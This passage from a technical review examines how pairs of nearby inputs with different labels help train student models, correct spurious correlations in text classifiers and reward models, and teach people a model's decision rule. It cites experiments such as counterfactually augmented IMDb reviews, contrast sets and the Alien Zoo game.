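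Even the narrower version assumes that each label is drawn at random with the teacher's probability, whereas the students in the experiments receive the probability itself. A logistic student given exact probabilities could find $w$ by solving a few linear equations, and confident inputs would work as well as uncertain ones. More importantly, the weight $p(1-p)$ depends only on how unsure the teacher is, so by this argument any uncertain input is useful, whether or not it belongs to a pair.

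### Short pairs and close boundaries

The second argument does depend on pairs, and it covers curved boundaries. It bounds the Hausdorff distance between the teacher's boundary and the student's. This is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other, so when it is small, the two boundaries are close everywhere.

The proof goes as follows:

1. The two members of a pair get different labels from the teacher, so the teacher's boundary crosses the segment between them.
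2. The student agrees with the teacher at both ends, so its boundary crosses the same segment.
3. If no pair is longer than $\alpha$, the two crossings are at most $\alpha$ apart.
4. If every point on the teacher's boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of one of the teacher's crossings, it is within $\alpha+\varepsilon$ of the student's boundary.
5. If every point on the student's boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of one of the student's crossings, it is within $\alpha+\varepsilon$ of the teacher's boundary.

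The Hausdorff distance is therefore at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. The alternative does not have to be the nearest one. Any two inputs that are close together and have different labels can serve as a pair, which suits software that only approximates the nearest alternative.

The fifth step assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. Suppose the student has learned the bank's boundary correctly but also approves applicants in a small region, far from every pair, where the bank would reject them. It agrees with the teacher on all the training data, but the edge of that region may be far from the teacher's boundary. The theorem excludes this student only by assuming that the pairs cover the student's boundary too. Without that assumption, the proof establishes only half of the result, that the student has a boundary near every part of the teacher's boundary.

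The number of crossings needed to cover the teacher's boundary grows quickly with the number of variables. With three variables that each run from 0 to 1, a flat boundary parallel to one face of the cube is a unit square, and about 40 well-placed crossings put every point on it within 0.1 of a crossing. With 11 variables, the same coverage takes at least 4 billion crossings. Hamman and colleagues apply the theorem to the numerical codes that a language model computes from a sentence, which have far more than 11 dimensions, and they train some students on four pairs. Unless real sentences occupy a very small part of that space, $\varepsilon$ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

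The term $\alpha$ can also be loose. The bank's pair from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6) has length 2, and the student that puts its boundary halfway between these points is off by 1. This student agrees with the teacher's decisions at both points, so the argument does not rule out the boundary shift that clamping was designed to prevent.

Still, the two terms help in thinking about how to use a fixed number of examples. Pairing makes $\alpha$ small, but it uses two examples at each place along the boundary, so the examples cover half as many places and $\varepsilon$ is larger.

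### Eight examples or four pairs

Hamman and colleagues tested the method on six text-classification tasks. Five involve deciding whether a review or tweet is positive, and the sixth, CoLA, involves deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained a teacher on the full dataset, then gave the student, a smaller pretrained language model, only $k$ examples, with $k$ between 8 and 512.

To make each alternative, they asked the language model GPT-4o for the smallest edit that would reverse the label, such as turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". They then checked that the teacher's prediction had changed. They compared two students trained on the same total number of inputs. One got $k$ real inputs, and the other got $k/2$ real inputs with an alternative for each. The real inputs were balanced between the classes, so the mix of labels can't explain the results.

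Accuracy with a student less than half the teacher's size, averaged over five runs, was:

| Task | $k=8$: inputs | $k=8$: pairs | $k=64$: inputs | $k=64$: pairs | $k=512$: inputs | $k=512$: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CoLA | 69.3% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 71.4% | 83.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
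| SST2 (film reviews) | 61.7% | 71.9% | 82.0% | 82.7% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4% | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 58.0% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 75.4% | 80.2% | 78.4% |

The average gain from pairs is 7.2 points with eight examples, 1.9 with 64 and nothing with 512. The gain also shrinks as examples increase in a second form of distillation, in which the student is also trained to match the teacher's internal activity layer by layer. With eight examples, pairs raised this method's accuracy on IMDB from 76.0% to 86.1%. Across both forms, pairs did worse than unpaired inputs in 9 of the 12 comparisons at $k=512$, though often by less than a point.

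Hamman and colleagues suggest that the alternatives become redundant. The trade-off between $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ offers a similar explanation. With eight examples, a student has little information about which differences matter, and a pair isolates one. After hundreds of examples, it has mostly learned which differences matter, and may improve more with 256 new reviews than with edited copies of those it already has.

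This pattern didn't always hold for students and teachers from another model family, Qwen2.5. At $k=8$, pairs raised accuracy on IMDB from 67.8% to 80.0% but lowered it on Sentiment140 from 58.6% to 55.6%. On CoLA, they made almost no difference at $k=8$ but added six points at $k=128$.

The researchers also tried removing the teacher's probabilities, so that the student saw only labels. Accuracy on SST2 was then:

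| $k$ | With probabilities: inputs | With probabilities: pairs | Labels only: inputs | Labels only: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.7% | 71.9% | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| 16 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| 32 | 75.7% | 82.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| 512 | 89.9% | 89.2% | 81.5% | 79.2% |

At $k=32$, almost all of the gain disappears without the probabilities. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with random numbers, pairs changed the results by at most about two points at any $k$, sometimes for the worse. The clamping experiments suggest that this is because the student can't tell from a bare label whether an alternative is near the boundary or deep inside the other class, whereas a probability of 60% places it near the boundary. The labels-only columns are more relevant to a learner who sees only the bank's decisions, and their results are much less encouraging.

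These results may not show that pairs reveal a teacher's boundary, for two reasons. First, the scores measure accuracy against the true labels, not agreement with the teacher. The teachers were right only 83% to 96% of the time, so a student could become more accurate without getting any closer to its teacher. Second, the alternatives came from GPT-4o, which is far more capable than any of the teachers, and its edits reflect its own knowledge of what makes a review negative. A comparison with a student given four real reviews and four unrelated ones written by GPT-4o would separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of GPT-4o's knowledge.

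It's also unclear how many of these alternatives are near the boundary. "I love this movie" and "I dislike this movie" differ by one word, but a good teacher may classify both with high confidence. Both sentences would then get little weight under Fisher information, and the benefit would have to come from the contrast between them.

### When uncertain inputs harm the student

The Fisher argument implies that uncertain inputs should help a student even when the inputs are unpaired. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) tested something close to this in *COFFEQA* and found the opposite.

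They studied question answering, where the model reads a question and a passage and writes a short answer. The task has no fixed set of labels, so they define the boundary for a given question as the set of passages for which two answers are equally probable. Because a passage's distance from that boundary is hard to measure, they use the teacher's margin instead, which is small when the teacher is uncertain. To compute it, they take the gap between the log-probabilities of the teacher's two most probable continuations at each word or word fragment of the answer, then average the gaps.

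The researchers divided the inputs of each of five datasets into three groups by margin and trained each student on 100 inputs from one group. Students trained on the smallest-margin group gave exactly the right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 67% for students trained on either of the other groups. F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 66.0 for the smallest-margin group and 72 to 73 for the others.

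One likely reason is that a teacher's small margin on a real input may reflect a vague question, a confusing passage or a doubtful reference answer. Many such examples would harm a student trained on only 100. This problem doesn't arise in a logistic model, where the formula for Fisher information assumes that the teacher is correct and that uncertain inputs differ from the rest only in their position.

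Kehelella and Dutta's method, COFFEQA, keeps the uncertain inputs and gives each a partner. The smaller model GPT-4o-mini picks a different answer of the same kind (another city, say, or another date) and edits the passage as little as possible to support it. A filter then rejects edits that don't work on the teacher. Its score is

$$\frac{\text{teacher's loss on the new answer, with the edited passage}}{\text{teacher's loss on the new answer, with no passage}}\div(\text{match}+\text{a tiny constant})$$

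where "match" is the F1 between the teacher's own answer and the intended one. If the edited passage cuts the loss from 4 to 0.4 and the match is 0.5, the score is 0.2, which passes the usual limit of 0.3. With a match of 0.25 the score would be 0.4, and the edit would fail.

The main experiment again fixed the total number of examples, $k$, at between 16 and 256. One student received the $k$ inputs with the smallest margins, and the other received the $k/2$ smallest with their alternatives. With models from the T5 family, pairs raised the average F1 from 66.42 to 69.27. With Qwen2.5 the rise was smaller, from 66.21 to 67.72. Kehelella and Dutta also measured how well the students' answers matched the teacher's, which is closer to fidelity. With T5, pairs raised this score from 68.51 to 71.50.

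But the baseline in this comparison is the set of inputs that the researchers had already found worst to learn from. A fairer comparison would be with the best unpaired inputs, which pairs don't seem to beat. The 100 unpaired inputs with larger margins gave about 67% exact answers. Students trained on pairs averaged less, even with 256 examples. Their averages ranged from 59.5% to 64.8% with T5, depending on the budget and the form of distillation, and never exceeded 62.9% with Qwen2.5. This comparison is indirect, because Kehelella and Dutta didn't run the two methods against each other at the same budget.

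With standard distillation, the T5 student trained on unpaired small-margin inputs got worse as it received more of them, from 61.9% exact answers with 16 examples to 55.6% with 256. With pairs, it declined less, from 63.4% to 59.5%. Some of the benefit of pairs may therefore come simply from replacing half of the harmful inputs. The filter admits only passages from which the teacher can more or less recover the intended answer, so the alternatives are probably cleaner examples than the inputs they replace. Kehelella and Dutta found that students generally gained less without the filter, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that only genuine contrasts teach the student anything. Replacing the same half with unpaired inputs of larger margin would help distinguish these explanations.

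## Training on pairs that people have edited and labelled

The trainee loan officer wants to know who will actually repay, and so needs alternatives with true labels rather than a teacher model's labels. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to write such alternatives.

Researchers sampled 2,500 film reviews from the website IMDb, half of them positive, and asked crowd workers to rewrite each one so that the opposite label applied. The edited review had to make sense, and workers were to make only necessary changes. One changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Another called a captivating thriller "mind numbing" and put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep". Each review took about five minutes and earned the worker 65 cents. Researchers call the originals and edits together counterfactually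 augmented data.

Each worker decided what counted as a small change, because there was no formula for measuring distance. Two workers given the same review agreed on only about a quarter of the positions they edited.

### How an edit exposes a false clue

Suppose a review has two features, opinion words (+1 for praise, −1 for complaints) and genre (+1 for romance, −1 for horror). In the original data the two always agree:

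| Review | Opinion words | Genre | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original romance | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original horror | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited romance | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Edited horror | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ must output the exact label. The originals require only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so a classifier that uses only genre fits them perfectly. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, which give a well-reviewed horror film a score of 0. The edited romance adds the requirement $-w_1 + w_2 = -1$, which leaves $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ as the only solution.

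Even in real data, which are messier, any feature that editors leave unchanged appears once with each label, so on its own it no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to identify the misleading features beforehand. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one, and that these associations disappeared when they added the edited reviews to the training data.

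The student doesn't need to know the selection rule for this to work, or even which reviews form a pair. Ordinary training on the labels is enough, provided the editors leave the irrelevant features unchanged.

### What the edits did for film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers, including a support vector machine (SVM), which here is a linear classifier of word frequencies, and BERT, a pretrained language model. Accuracy was:

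| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison because both use the same number of training reviews. Replacing half of the originals with edited reviews lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on edited ones. Even when BERT was trained on 19,000 originals, it scored lower on edited reviews than when it was trained on the mix.

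But the edited test reviews came from the same editing exercise as the training edits, which left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Better evidence comes from Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, which nobody had edited. With training sets of equal size, a mix of original and edited reviews beat originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

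In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested whether the words that editors change also matter on other data. They replaced those words with random ones in the original training reviews, and an SVM then lost about 11 points of accuracy on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp either way, but more than twice as much when the replaced words were the ones editors had changed.

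They also replaced the human editors with four programs that flip a review's sentiment. Training on the programs' output beat training on an equal number of original reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons, while training on the human edits did so in all 12. So besides changing the label, an edit has to change the right parts of the review and keep the rest.

### Contrast sets

Pairs like these can also be used to test a model. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers make small changes to test items in ten datasets, most of which the researchers had built themselves. These changes usually altered the correct answer, whereas adversarial changes alter only the model's answer. A test item and its edited versions form a contrast set, which samples the true boundary near that item.

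Five of the ten results, with scores in percent (F1 for the passages with arithmetic), were:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Sets with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
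| Questions about a passage that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Across the ten datasets, the drop from original to edited items ranged from 4.6 to 25.7 points. The edited items weren't simply harder, since the researchers lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves.

The last column is often the most informative. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, should attach "with forks" to "ate" in "we ate spaghetti with forks", but "with meatballs" to "spaghetti" in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser in this study got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs, because it mostly made the same choice regardless of the phrase. It can still score well on an ordinary test, since that choice is right for many sentences.

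Failing a contrast set shows that the model has put the boundary in the wrong place, but passing is weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because a few edits can't cover every input near the original item.

### What the editors leave alone

The results were much less encouraging for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton took 1,666 training examples from the SNLI dataset and collected four edits of each, for a total of about 8,300 examples including the originals. BERT trained on this set scored 67.1% on edited test examples, against 55.4% for BERT trained on 8,300 unedited examples. On ordinary SNLI examples, the model trained with edits scored lower, 73.5% against 77.8%.

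Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models on the same data and tested them on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from a wider range of sources. They used RoBERTa, a stronger model based on BERT, and again used 8,300 examples in each set. The edited set gave better results than the original 1,700 examples alone but no better than the unedited set, so the edits helped no more than new examples would have.

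One likely reason is that edits repeat most of the text they start from. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences and the unedited set 60,200. Huang and colleagues also used a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. On this test, training on the edited set gave worse results than training on only the 1,700 originals it included.

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza and the hypothesis says that two children are eating. An editor who wants a contradiction could change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always choose the verb, number words appear equally often with both labels. The model then learns to ignore them for the same reason it learned to ignore genre, even though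 number words are real clues that nobody happened to edit.

Joshi and He make this precise for a linear model with unlimited data. Let $a$ be the share of the genuine signal that lies in the features editors change, and let the false clue be as strong as all the genuine features together. The error is the average squared difference from the output of an ideal model that ignores the false clue, on new data where that clue means nothing. Working through their assumptions gives

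$$\text{error without edits}=\frac16,\qquad \text{error with edits}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

Complete edits ($a=1$) remove the error, but edits that cover less than half of the signal do more harm than good. (Joshi and He put the break-even point higher, at about 0.77, but the set-up they describe gives one half.)

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with training on 1,400 unedited examples. Accuracy on test examples with different types of edit was:

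| Training set | Word swaps | Insertions | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on, but on other types they often did worse than a baseline trained on unedited data. Training on phrase replacements carried over best to other types, probably because that category is so broad. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400.

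In their experiments, edits helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, much as the benefit of pairs faded with more data in the distillation experiments. Edits also helped less when the student was better pretrained. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

The edits also made negation words an even stronger sign of contradiction than in the original data, because workers often produced contradictions by inserting "not". On examples where negation is misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on one test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another.

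This may explain why film reviews worked so much better. Someone who makes a long negative review positive has to reverse nearly every opinion in it, which comes close to a complete edit. In natural language inference, changing one word is often enough to change the label, and the other words that could have changed it stay the same. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

Another argument for edits is that they cost less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers edit yes/no questions about passages. For the same number of questions, edited ones were about as useful as new ones on two of three test sets. But they estimate that a new question costs around 60 cents and an edited one 20 cents, so 1,500 new questions cost as much as 3,000 questions in groups of four (one new and three edited). Training on the larger set gave accuracy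 about 10 points higher on a contrast set and 5 points higher on questions from another dataset. The gain comes from getting more examples for the money, so it disappears if editing takes as long as writing. Huang and colleagues report that another study of language inference found that editing did take as long.

It's also doubtful that the smallest edit is the best one. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a program to rewrite reviews, keeping them similar to the originals but allowing larger changes. In some settings these rewrites trained better sentiment classifiers than the human edits did.

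### Pairs written by language models

Language models now write edits for almost nothing, which changes the argument about cost. But the labels may be wrong, because often no person checks them.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows that checking edits before training on them can substantially improve results. The task is to judge the opinion about one aspect of a text, such as the food in a restaurant review. A model trained only on original data scored 62.8% on edited test pairs. Adding edits from a simple prompt raised this to 68.7%, and adding edits that had passed validation raised it to 74.6%. The model already scored 87.2% on ordinary test data, and the study reports that the added edits helped mainly on the edited pairs.

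This is the same pattern as in 2019, but some recent comparisons omit the unedited training set of equal size that the earlier studies used as a control. *iFlip* (2026), for example, compares a model trained on $N$ originals with one trained on the same originals plus $N$ edits, so any gain could come from having twice as much data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) targets false clues directly. It first finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label. A language model then writes examples that keep the phrase but have a different label, and several models check the results. This could prevent the problem with "not", where editors strengthened a false clue without noticing, but only for clues that are short phrases.

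The largest recent use is in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses to help developers train it towards the responses people prefer. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people chose one, and it can easily learn to give longer or more technical responses higher scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this with pairs that differ mainly in one such feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite both responses so that traces of rewriting would not affect the scores. The preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

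They then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the response with more of the feature was always labelled as worse. Disagreement fell to 32.5%, with no loss of overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test. Unlike the edits to the film reviews, these edits change the false clue and leave the quality alone, so someone has to identify the clue first. The fixed label will also sometimes be wrong. When only one of two responses in the original training data used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time.

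In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to ignore false clues without naming them. A language model lists the qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to be better or worse on one quality at a time. A more accurate response may also come out longer, which would create a new false clue. So the researchers also attach the same two responses to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither response answers the new question, but they still differ in length, so the reward model learns to ignore length. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, and accuracy in the safety category rose by up to 13.2.

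Coverage is still a problem, because models learn from these pairs only the qualities on the language model's list. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs of good and deceptively appealing responses, and found severe failures concentrated in particular subcategories. Its remedy uses a small number of pairs to find the directions in a reward model's internal activity that separate the two kinds of response, then removes those directions from the final scoring step without further training. This worked better than fine-tuning, but the directions still come from subcategories that the researchers selected.

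## Whether people can learn a model's rule from nearest alternatives

A program can use a refused loan application and its nearest alternative to compute a plane at right angles to the difference between them, but people can't do this by looking at the pair. To find out whether such pairs still help people, researchers often ask them to predict what a model will do. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines forward simulation as estimating the model's output for a given input. The share of correct estimates measures the person's fidelity to the model. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one attribute of the input to get a different output.

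Some of the clearest gains from counterfactual explanations come from a game that tests something slightly different.

### The Alien Zoo

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, asked people to look after a pack of imaginary aliens. Players make each meal from five plants, with up to six leaves of each, and have to discover which plants the aliens need. The setting is deliberately strange, so that nobody starts with useful beliefs about it. The game works like this:

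1. The player serves a meal.
2. A decision tree, which the researchers trained on invented data, predicts how well the pack will grow. The pack starts at 20 and gains or loses up to ten aliens a round, but it never falls below two.
3. After every second round, the player sees a summary of the last two meals and their results. Players in the explanation group also see, for each meal, a changed meal that would have worked better.

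The game lasts twelve rounds, and the best players earn a bonus.

In the first experiment, three plants mattered. More leaves of plant 2, up to five, made a meal better, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Players who saw only the summary learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment without the condition on plant 5. They recruited 45 people for each experiment and excluded those who failed attention checks or kept repeating the same answers, which left 39 in the first and 43 in the second.

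In the first experiment, nobody in the control group had a pack above the minimum of two by the last round. The explanation group's packs grew, and the difference between the groups was significant from round 9. In the second experiment, some control players improved, but the explanation group was significantly ahead from round 5.

After the game, players said which of the five plants were relevant and which were irrelevant, and rated the feedback:

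| | Three plants matter: summary only | Three plants matter: with alternatives | Two plants matter: summary only | Two plants matter: with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of five, asked for relevant plants | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct out of five, asked for irrelevant plants | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Rated helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

In the second experiment, the explanation group did much better in the game but no better on these questions overall. However, everyone in the explanation group named plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of the control group.

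A player can do well in this game without learning the rule. The tree rates every suggested meal higher than the player's own, so copying the suggestion into the next round gives a better result.

The control group also lacked good examples. Only 12% of possible meals meet the conditions on plants 4 and 5 in the first experiment, and 29% meet the condition on plant 4 in the second. A control player could easily serve many meals without finding a good one, while the explanation group received better meals at every feedback screen. Mansouri and colleagues separated the benefit of seeing any example of the other class from that of seeing a near one. The meal experiments can't do that, because no third group saw good meals unrelated to its own choices.

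### Closest against plausible

A few months earlier, Kuhl and colleagues had run a version of the game that was closer to such a test. All players received alternatives, and only the rule for selecting them differed. One group saw the closest better meal, and the other saw a plausible counterfactual, which here meant a meal from the tree's training data. To make sure the two kinds of alternative would differ, the researchers trained the tree on a sparse sample of the possible meals. They predicted that the plausible group would learn more, because repeatedly seeing real data would give players a more accurate picture of it.

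They recruited 100 people, 50 for each group, who again played twelve rounds. Quality checks removed ten people from the closest group and sixteen from the plausible group, leaving 40 and 34.

Contrary to the prediction, the closest group was ahead at the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The two groups' packs developed differently over the rounds (p = .017 for the interaction between group and round), but averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .11).

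The scoring makes the size of the final gap hard to interpret. In this version, each round multiplied the pack by a factor between zero and two, so a player who doubled the pack in each of the last five rounds would multiply it by 32. Kuhl and colleagues later switched to adding and subtracting aliens because a few players with very large packs could dominate the results. Multiplication turns a small, steady advantage per meal into a gap that widens every round. The late divergence therefore suggests that the closest group was choosing better meals, but it is weak evidence that they were learning faster.

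The closest group was no better at naming the plants that mattered:

| Correct out of five | Closest | Plausible | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for relevant plants | 2.85 | 3.21 | 2.5 |
| Asked for irrelevant plants | 3.13 | 3.18 | 2.5 |

Neither difference between the groups is significant. On relevant plants, the plausible group's score differs significantly from guessing (p = .005), but the closest group's does not (p = .33).

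This is odd, because the closest alternatives should have made the relevant plants easier to spot. Changing a plant that the tree doesn't use moves the alternative further from the original meal without improving it, so an exactly nearest alternative changes only plants that the tree uses. A meal from the training data may differ in any of the five plants. A player who knew how the alternatives were selected could have identified relevant plants by noting which ones kept changing. The group shown the closest alternatives apparently didn't do this, or didn't do it often enough to affect its score. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players may form a rough model that supports good choices before they can say which plants matter, but copying the suggestions would produce the same pattern.

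They offer several explanations for the closest group's success:

- Novices have no idea which alien meals are common, so a realistic suggestion means nothing special to them.
- People tend to find an imagined alternative more plausible when it resembles what actually happened, so the closest meals may have seemed the more plausible ones.
- A suggestion close to the player's own meal may create a feeling of having just missed, which motivates people to improve.
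- A suggestion with larger changes may take more mental effort to absorb.

The last three depend on the size of the change, and the plausible alternatives involved larger changes. So the experiment can't show whether restricting suggestions to real data does harm in itself. Adding a group that saw unrealistic meals as far away as the plausible ones would separate the effect of size from the effect of plausibility. Size is the more interesting possibility for the claim about learning, because it would mean that nearness itself helps people.

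### Predicting the model's output

Other studies ask people to predict a model's decisions directly, usually on cases that the researchers have chosen. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used a simulated app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It considers units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person has a full stomach. The 127 participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each answer, along with one of three texts:

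- The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- The causal group would read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The control group would read only that John was over the limit.

Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback. Over both halves, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant (p = .003), at about two more correct answers in every 40.

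Warren and colleagues interpret this as an improvement without learning, because the advantage was no larger in the second half than in the first. That seems too pessimistic, because people saw each explanation only after they had answered, so even in the first half it could only help with later cases. People had learned something from the explanations, though not much.

The counterfactual group also saw 80 labelled cases in the first half, counting the alternatives, while the control group saw 40. A control group with 40 extra ordinary cases might have done just as well.

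The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. Whichever text they had read, people improved between the two halves only on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each. In the second half, they did worst on weight and drinking time, which had 36 and 60 different values in the test material.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test. Their participants first predicted a classifier's decisions after seeing examples without explanations, then made the same predictions again with explanations available. This keeps the number of explained cases fixed. They also balanced the cases so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right, because otherwise people could score well by guessing the true label. (Researchers now use this kind of test with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model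 Behavior?* (2026), participants had to predict the model's answer rather than give the answer they believed.)

One of the five methods that Hase and Bansal compared, called Decision Boundary, searches for an input with a different decision and as few edits as possible. It then shows the edits one at a time, with the classifier's confidence after each. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

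| Test | Accuracy before | Change with Decision Boundary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63% | −1.9 | −15 to +11 |
| Census incomes | 71% | +5.3 | −5 to +15 |
| New inputs | 70% | −0.9 | −13 to +11 |
| Edited versions of inputs already seen | 63% | +2.5 | −9 to +14 |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same responses in different ways. With 39 tests spread over five methods, the intervals are wide enough to include both a ten-point gain and a small loss on the income data. LIME, which lists the features that push the decision each way and how strongly, was the only method with a clear gain on the income data, raising accuracy by 11 points.

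An example from the film reviews shows how a contrast pair can fail to teach. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its decision for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The Decision Boundary explanation showed them a different, negative version, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". It is hard to tell whether the two edited reviews are similar in the ways that matter to the classifier. The pair gives people a point across the boundary, but to predict a new case from it they would need to judge the distance between reviews as the model measures it, and they don't.

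van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested contrast pairs with healthy volunteers who imagined having type 1 diabetes and received computer advice about insulin doses. One group saw two past situations, both as similar as possible to the current one but on opposite sides of the boundary between the advised dose and another. A second group read the boundary as a rule, for example that the advice would change if the temperature were above 30 degrees. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither style improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers had expected the examples to teach less than the rules, because people who see two examples have to infer the boundary between them.

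### Ranges instead of single alternatives

If people struggle mainly to infer the boundary, an explanation could show them more of it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tried this with a model that predicts house prices from ten features. One group saw a single alternative, which showed changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. A second group saw a range explanation, which gave a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A third group saw a score for each feature's contribution to the price, and a fourth received no explanation.

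According to the methods section, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 236 participants to one of the four groups, so the comparisons are between different people, although each person did many trials. The abstract instead calls this a within-subjects experiment, which would mean that everyone tried every kind of explanation.

In the first task, participants saw 20 houses, each with the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. People with ranges made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Single alternatives reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .08). The two reductions are similar, and Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so the experiment gives little reason to think ranges are better than single alternatives.

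They treat this task as a measure of how well people understood the model, but the model's prediction was on the screen, so a person could get closer to the true price just by trusting it more. The results of the third task make this explanation more likely. Participants could either let the model estimate a price or estimate it themselves. When they had full information about the house, those who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group did.

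The second task is a better test of learning. Participants saw 20 more houses without a prediction or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the model's price. After each answer, they saw both prices and the explanation. No group was significantly better than any other at estimating either price.

### What separates gains from null results

The studies differ in what people could do with an alternative after seeing it:

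| Task | Alternatives to whose inputs? | What people then did | Alternatives compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Zoo | The player's own | Chose another meal | Much better packs |
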